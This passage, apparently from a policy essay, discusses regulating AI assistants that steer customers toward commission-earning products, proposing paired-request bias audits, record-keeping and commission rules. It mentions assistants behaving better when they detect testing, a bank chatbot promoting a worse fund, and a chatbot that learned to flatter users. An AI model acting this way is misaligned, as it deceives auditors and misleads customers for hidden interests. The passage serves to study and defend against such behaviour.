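Breaches of a duty of loyalty are also hard to prove. A customer sees one recommendation and can't tell whether a hidden objective or an ordinary error produced it. The provider holds the assistant's instructions, and a model trained on sales may have no written instruction to favour anything.

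An auditor can test an assistant for bias without having to establish the provider's motive. The auditor could run the same customer requests twice, changing only which product earns the provider a commission. If the recommendations shift towards the product that earns the commission, the assistant is biased. About 400 conversations in each version would usually be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in how often the assistant recommends a product. This test is cheap for a large company. A small shop could rely on its supplier's test, but only if the supplier had used the shop's own instructions.

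An AI assistant may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The European Commission lists this behaviour as an example of a deceptive technique that the AI Act may prohibit, but a prohibition does not help an auditor who has been fooled. A company could also change the assistant's instructions after an audit. Greubel and colleagues therefore suggest that firms record their recommendations and the alternatives they considered. An authority could then compare these records with the audit results.

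They also suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could trigger a review, but this signal is probably too weak. Investors who used the bank's chatbot rated its advice 3.98 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.76 when it promoted the worse one. A bank that saw only an average of 3.76 would have little reason to worry.

A ban on undisclosed commissions is the easiest of these proposals to enforce, since an authority can compare a company's contracts with what it tells customers. But the ban would not cover a bank that promotes its own funds without receiving a commission, or a chatbot that learned to flatter people because flattery kept them talking. A company could also disclose its commission and still give the same biased advice.

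Banning commissions altogether would go further, but it would eliminate some free advice, and customers who can't afford a fee might then get none. A compromise would be to let providers earn the same commission whichever product the user chooses. Providers would still profit from making a sale, but they would no longer earn more when the assistant recommends the more expensive flight.
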